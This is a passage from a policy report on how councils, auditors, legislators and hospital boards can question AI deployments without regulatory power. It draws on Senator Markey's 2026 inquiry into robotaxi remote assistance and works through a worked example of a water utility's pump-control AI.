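However, binding rules cost money and can delay useful technology. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the July changes were mostly cosmetic, gaining time without fixing the problem. Delay can also lead to injuries. If driverless cars reduce injuries as much as the Waymo comparisons suggest, a rule that keeps them off the road for a year allows injuries they would have prevented, even though no one can identify the people affected.

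Green's objection also applies here, because a legal duty to provide oversight may reassure the public without protecting it. This is a stronger argument against a vague duty than against a binding one. The alarm monitor and the 30-second call limit are both mandatory, easy to check and hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. But they cover only a small part of the risk, and a law containing only such rules would miss any failure its drafters had not foreseen. A general duty with specific tests for known dangers would be better than either alone.

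In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the European rules. The European standards still in development could provide a measure of effective oversight, which enforcement alone cannot, but a water company would need them well before December 2027 to have time to test its operators.

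## The questions a body without regulatory power should ask

A city council that has to decide in early 2027 whether its water utility may use AI can ask how many planted faults the operators catch. It cannot wait for the European standards, which would not apply outside Europe. An accident investigator, an auditor, a senator or a hospital board can ask the same question. Such non-regulatory bodies can ask, investigate, publish and recommend, but they cannot license, fine or give orders to the companies they question.

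### Who can ask

| Body | What it can obtain | What it can do with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigator, such as the NTSB | Evidence about an accident, by subpoena if necessary | Publish the causes and recommend changes |
| Public auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The records of government agencies | Report to the legislature and follow up its recommendations |
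| Standards institute, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Its own test results, and what companies volunteer | Publish methods that others can adopt |
| Single legislator | Whatever the recipient of a letter chooses to send | Publish it, question witnesses, propose a law |
| City council | Documents from a utility that it owns or funds | Withhold money or approval |
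| Hospital board | The hospital's own records and staff | Refuse to buy a product, or have staff switch it off |
| Research institute | Public documents, interviews and any access a company grants | Publish analysis and advice |

The NTSB is the best placed of these bodies to obtain evidence, but it is slow. Koopman expects its investigation of Waymo's school bus incidents to take 12 to 24 months, too long for a school district that has to make a decision this term. The board addresses each recommendation to a particular company or agency and records whether it considers the reply acceptable. Koopman lists six recommendations on automated vehicles, going back to 2015, for which the board had rated the federal response unacceptable by 2021. In two of them, made after the Tempe crash, the board asked the regulator to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and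 to check those assessments, including how companies monitor their drivers. Koopman thinks even ignored recommendations are useful because they put on record what the industry should be doing.

An auditor can find a serious gap without examining any software. In December 2024 the GAO reviewed the AI risk assessments that federal agencies had written for sectors such as energy, water and transport. None of the assessments measured both how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do, so the agencies had no sound basis for deciding which risks to reduce first. A city council could check whether its own utility's risk assessment measures both.

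NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It gives councils and suppliers a shared vocabulary but doesn't set a minimum standard that products must meet, so a council can't tell how well a product works from a supplier's claim that it "follows NIST".

City councils and hospital boards have an advantage over the national bodies because they can ask these questions before anyone signs a contract. Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and businesses to act now, before changing course becomes too expensive. They note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting security problems ever since.

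### Senator Markey's inquiry

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Markey sent 14 questions about the people who help driverless vehicles remotely to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (Markey, 2026). A single senator cannot force a company to answer such a letter. Markey asked what the remote helpers could make a vehicle do, whether they could drive it, where they worked, and how the companies screened them and managed their fatigue. He also asked how often vehicles requested help, how often the answer changed the vehicle's plan, and what the average and longest delays were before a person responded. He asked for details of every near miss in which remote help had played a part, and for internal policies on matters such as the number of vehicles per person.

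The first disclosure came a day later, when Waymo's chief safety officer said under Markey's questioning at a Senate hearing that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

All seven companies had replied in writing by the end of March. Tesla said that its remote operators can directly control steering, braking or acceleration as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Markey's letter had stated that remote operators don't do this, and he learned otherwise only because he asked about remote driving anyway. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. This difference gives a legislator a good reason to ask Aurora how accuracy changes towards the end of a shift, though it doesn't prove that May Mobility's service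 is safer.

No company disclosed how often its vehicles request help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential, Nuro said details could create security weaknesses, and Tesla left the question out of its reply. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies" and expressed confidence in its approach.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026. The company presented this as progress, and its cars may well have become better at driving around obstacles, but the percentages don't show how many interactions there were in total. If there were 1,000 in 2022, about 900 involved obstacles. A 6 per cent share in 2026 could mean 60 out of 1,000 or 600 out of 10,000, and in the second case the cars would need far more help than before.

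Only Motional clearly answered the question about near misses, saying it had had none in which remote help played a part. Aurora repeated that its specialists only give advice. Waymo declined to answer on 17 February, citing confidentiality, five weeks after an agent's wrong answer had sent one of its cars past a school bus in Austin. The NTSB published a preliminary account of the incident two weeks later.

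Markey asked companies how long it takes a person to begin responding to a vehicle's request, but most answered an easier question. Waymo's figures, given in milliseconds, cover only the signal delay. Markey's staff then sent follow-up questions and obtained some worst-case figures, including 500 milliseconds from May Mobility, whose usual delay is 100 to 140 milliseconds, and 333 milliseconds from Zoox.

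The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) treats these signal delays as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay makes remote advice dangerous. The report would have been stronger if it had concentrated on waiting times, because a vehicle's five-minute wait for a free agent is about 900 times as long as Zoox's worst signal delay.

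Markey published the report and the companies' full replies on 31 March. He wrote to the federal road safety regulator the same day to ask for an investigation, while accepting that remote operators are not inherently unsafe and may be an important back-up (Markey, 2026). He also announced a bill that would set standards for the operators' location and qualifications and for signal delay, and would require companies to report data (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

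Other lawmakers have taken up some of the same issues. A House committee approved a transport bill with the first federal framework for driverless trucks (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). The bill would require the trucks' remote assistants to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026).

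California has gone further with Senate Bill 1246, which its governor signed on 30 September, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From July 2028, the bill requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once, and enough staff to respond immediately, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Companies must send the state quarterly data on stalled vehicles, crashes and emergency responses, and the state must publish summaries. City attorneys can sue over some violations.

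The law lets companies estimate that largest number themselves, so a company that underestimates it could have too little capacity and still comply on paper. The law's official summary also doesn't list the frequency of ordinary requests for help among the data companies must report. The legislature's stated reasons for the law don't mention Markey's inquiry, and San Francisco's blackout would have been reason enough to act. The inquiry's clearest achievement is a public set of replies to the same questions, which anyone can compare.

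### Ten questions

Gaube and colleagues designed their template for auditors as well as for the organisations that run AI. Its questions are about what signals the overseers receive, how often they check them, what authority they have and how they record their decisions. Most councils and boards will have less time than a professional auditor, and they need answers they can check. These ten questions cover the most important points.

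1. **What can the AI change, directly or through another system?** A product described as advisory may still be able to send commands. The best evidence is a list of every pump, valve and setting that the AI's account can alter, taken from the controllers themselves. "It only supports decisions" is a weak answer because it describes the product's purpose and leaves out its connections. Tesla gave Markey a better kind of answer about its remote staff, listing commands they can send, such as moving a car a short distance or rebooting it.

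2. **Who can stop it, and how long does that take?** A company can show this with an unannounced drill on a night shift. The clock should run from the first sign of trouble until the equipment is in a safe state and no scheduled commands remain. "Operators can override it at any time" doesn't show that they would know when to.

3. **What happens when a sensor, a data link or the supplier fails?** The company should answer for each separately. A supplier that goes out of business, for example, may leave software running that nobody can repair. Good evidence would be the results of tests that simulated each failure. Nuro told Markey that a car that loses its connection will come to a "safe state", but not where it would stop or who would move it.

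4. **Which protections would still work if the AI and its data were wrong?** The answer should name the sensor, computer and power supply behind each protection and give the date of its last test. Nuro's reply refers to "multiple independent layers of protection", including technical controls, procedures and monitoring. The layers may well be independent, but an outsider cannot tell from that description whether two of them share a part.

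5. **How busy are the overseers in their worst hour?** A council should ask for the log of the busiest hour in the past year, with the number of requests, the staff on duty and the longest wait. Waymo gave Markey only an average response time. Zoox gave a more useful answer, though without figures: it monitors how busy its staff are and can take robotaxis out of service if they need relief.

6. **How often did people override the AI, and were they right?** Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Operators reject 40, but only 30 of those were wrong. They have caught 60 per cent of the errors and rejected ten good recommendations. A company that reported only the 4 per cent override rate could present it as proof that the model is reliable. To answer properly, it has to check a sample of the accepted recommendations too, or plant some errors and count how many the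 operators catch.

7. **When did staff last run the service without the AI?** The company should give the date, how long the exercise lasted, who took part and what went wrong. A certificate saying that staff have completed training in manual operation is weaker evidence, especially if the equipment has changed since then. If nothing at all went wrong, the exercise was probably too easy.

8. **Who approves updates, and can staff reverse them?** A good answer gives the version now in use, its test results, the person who approved it, and the date when staff last practised restoring the previous one. "The supplier continuously improves the model" is a reason for concern if nobody at the utility checks the improvements.

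9. **Which near misses has the company recorded?** Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. The record should say what stopped each one and what the company changed afterwards. An answer of "none" needs a definition of a near miss and an account of how staff look for them. When Markey asked about near misses, May Mobility referred him to federal crash reports, which leave out most events that did not end in a crash.

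10. **Who answers for harm?** The evidence is in contracts and insurance policies, and in the name of a manager who has the authority to suspend the AI. "The operator remains responsible at all times" is the answer to worry about most, because it could make the operator a scapegoat.

### A water utility and its council

Suppose a town of 60,000 people owns its water utility. The state regulates the utility, but the city council controls its budget. The utility wants money for an AI system that would set the water level at which the pumps start for each of 12 tanks. An operator would approve each change during the day, but the system would make changes by itself at night. The utility has run a six-month trial and answers the council's questions in writing.

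| Subject | The utility's answer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can change | The starting level of 12 pumps, between 2 and 3 metres; the controllers' own list is attached | Strong. The council should also ask who can widen the range |
| Stopping it | "An operator can stop it at any time" | Weak. It gives no time and no test |
| Failures | After five minutes without data, the old two-level rule takes over; staff tested this in March by unplugging the link | Good for a lost link, but it doesn't cover a false reading or the loss of the supplier |
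| Independent protections | "Every tank has a high-water alarm and an operator on duty" | Weak until the council knows which sensor sets off the alarm |
| Worst hour | "The operator handles six alarms an hour on average" | Weak. An average says nothing about a storm |
| Overrides | "Operators rejected only 3 per cent of recommendations" | Weak. They may have missed errors |
| Last manual run | "All operators have completed the training" | Weak. It gives no date |
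| Updates | A utility engineer tests each monthly version on past data before approving it | Fairly good. The council should ask for a test of restoring the old version |
| Near misses | Four, with dates and causes; in two cases an operator noticed the fault by chance | Strong, although it is the most alarming answer |
| Responsibility | "The duty operator" | Weak. The operator did not choose the system or the staffing |

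A council member who voted against the project because of the four near misses would teach the utility to report none next time. The list shows that somebody looks for problems and writes them down, and the two faults found by chance show where the utility needs better alarms.

The council follows up on the weak answers by asking to see the wiring diagram, the alarm log and the record of manual exercises. The diagram shows that the high-water alarms use the same sensors as the AI, and that only nine of the 12 tanks have a separate float switch. The log shows 70 alarms in the worst hour of a January storm. At two minutes each, they would have taken the one operator on duty 140 minutes. The last manual run was four years ago, before three of the five current operators joined.

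The council also asks the utility to plant 20 wrong recommendations among 200, and the operators catch 11. With so few planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Even at three-quarters, operators would approve one wrong recommendation in four, so daytime approval can't replace the float switches.

On this evidence, the council could reasonably fund the system at the nine tanks with float switches and withhold money for the other three until the utility installs switches there. It could also require a manual run before summer, a second operator on call during storms, and a named manager responsible for the system. The council can set these conditions without a regulator's powers because it is deciding how to spend the town's money. The switches and the manual run would probably cost little compared with the AI system, but the extra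 operator would be a continuing expense, which the utility should subtract from its expected savings.

If the utility had answered all ten questions well, the council would know that the utility had looked for how the system was most likely to fail, and it would have figures to compare with next year's, but it would still not know that the system was safe.

A hospital board could use most of the same questions for a sepsis alert. The alert moves no equipment, so the board would ask whose treatment it can speed up or delay. For the "manual run", the hospital could compare how quickly staff recognise sepsis with and without the alert. The board should also ask about patients the model doesn't score, because staff have no alert to override for them.

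### When the reply is marketing

One objection is that a company with no duty to answer will send marketing. The replies to Markey's inquiry support this. Tesla began its reply with its mission to bring the world "amazing abundance", and Waymo wrote at length about trips, jobs and crash rates. All seven companies withheld the figure he most wanted. Publishing such replies could also do harm if readers take a long letter as evidence that somebody has checked the company's claims.

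Wording matters more than the objection implies, although the objection is right about what polite questions can obtain. A company asked "How do you manage fatigue?" can respond by describing its good intentions. If it is asked for last month's shift rota, it can refuse, but it can't easily turn an existing document into publicity. Asking several companies for the same document also makes a refusal stand out. A town with only one water company can't make that comparison locally, but its council could ask neighbouring towns what their utilities disclose.

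Outside audits help less than they might appear to. Waymo told Markey that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of its sites and confirmed that its practices followed an industry guide, which is better evidence than Waymo's own description. But Markey had already complained that the guide contains little about staffing ratios or fallback plans and does not identify risks that remote assistance could introduce. Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, and a month later its agents fell behind during the San Francisco blackout. The auditors may have done their job properly without testing a surge in requests. A council that receives an audit certificate should therefore ask what the auditor tested, who wrote the standard and who paid.

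The best protection against marketing is evidence that the company doesn't control. Koopman points out that most of the reports of Waymos passing school buses came from Austin because the buses there have enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, reports depended on someone happening to see a violation. The Austin recordings were also hard for Waymo to dismiss as rumour. A city could record how long its fire crews wait for a robotaxi to move, and a hospital could keep its own count of missed diagnoses rather than rely on the supplier's.

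Some companies will refuse every request. A research institute or a senator can then only publish the refusal and pass the matter to someone with more power, as Markey did when he wrote to the regulator. A council or hospital board can decline to buy the system. It loses that option once it has bought the system and cannot run the service without it, which is another reason to ask early.

### Publishing without exposing weaknesses

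The council in the example now knows which three tanks lack a float switch. Residents have a right to know that the weakness exists, but a list of the tanks could help someone who wanted to cause a flood. The council therefore has to work out how to tell residents enough to judge the utility without helping an intruder choose a target.

| Finding | Publish | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Missing float switches | Three of 12 tanks lack one, and the date by which the utility will fit them | Which three |
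| Storm workload | Staff could handle fewer than half the alarms in the worst hour | The hours when fewest people are on duty |
| Test of the data link | The pumps returned to the old rule as planned | The make of the equipment and the layout of the network |
| Near misses | What went wrong, what stopped it and what changed | Staff names, and details of any fault that is still open |

Companies sometimes cite security to withhold much more than this. Nuro gave Markey no figure for how often its cars request help, although a monthly total would hardly help anyone attack them. A body given this reason can ask the company how the figure would help an attacker. It can also offer to publish a rounded number or an average across several companies, though averaging would be no use for a town with a single plant.

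Companies may also argue that information is commercially confidential. Aurora offered Markey a private briefing, and Waymo said it was willing to discuss its operations further with his office. Such briefings can be useful, but a legislator who accepts one without conditions may learn something important and be unable to repeat it. It is better for the legislator and the company to agree beforehand which kinds of facts will become public.

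The council should also ask how long to wait before publishing. Security researchers commonly tell a company about a weakness privately and say when they will publish, often 90 days later. Fitting equipment at a waterworks can take longer than correcting software, so the council might allow six months and ask for a temporary measure, such as keeping the AI away from the three tanks. If the public is in immediate danger, the council should warn people at once and tell them what to do, without explaining how someone could cause the failure.

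The council also has to be careful with its own files, because in many places people can request copies of documents it holds, and exemptions for security details vary. Members could read the wiring diagram at the utility's office and take away only their conclusions. Someone should keep the full findings in a restricted annex so that next year's council can check whether the utility did the work. If the tanks still have no float switches when the deadline passes, the council can publish that fact without saying where the tanks are.
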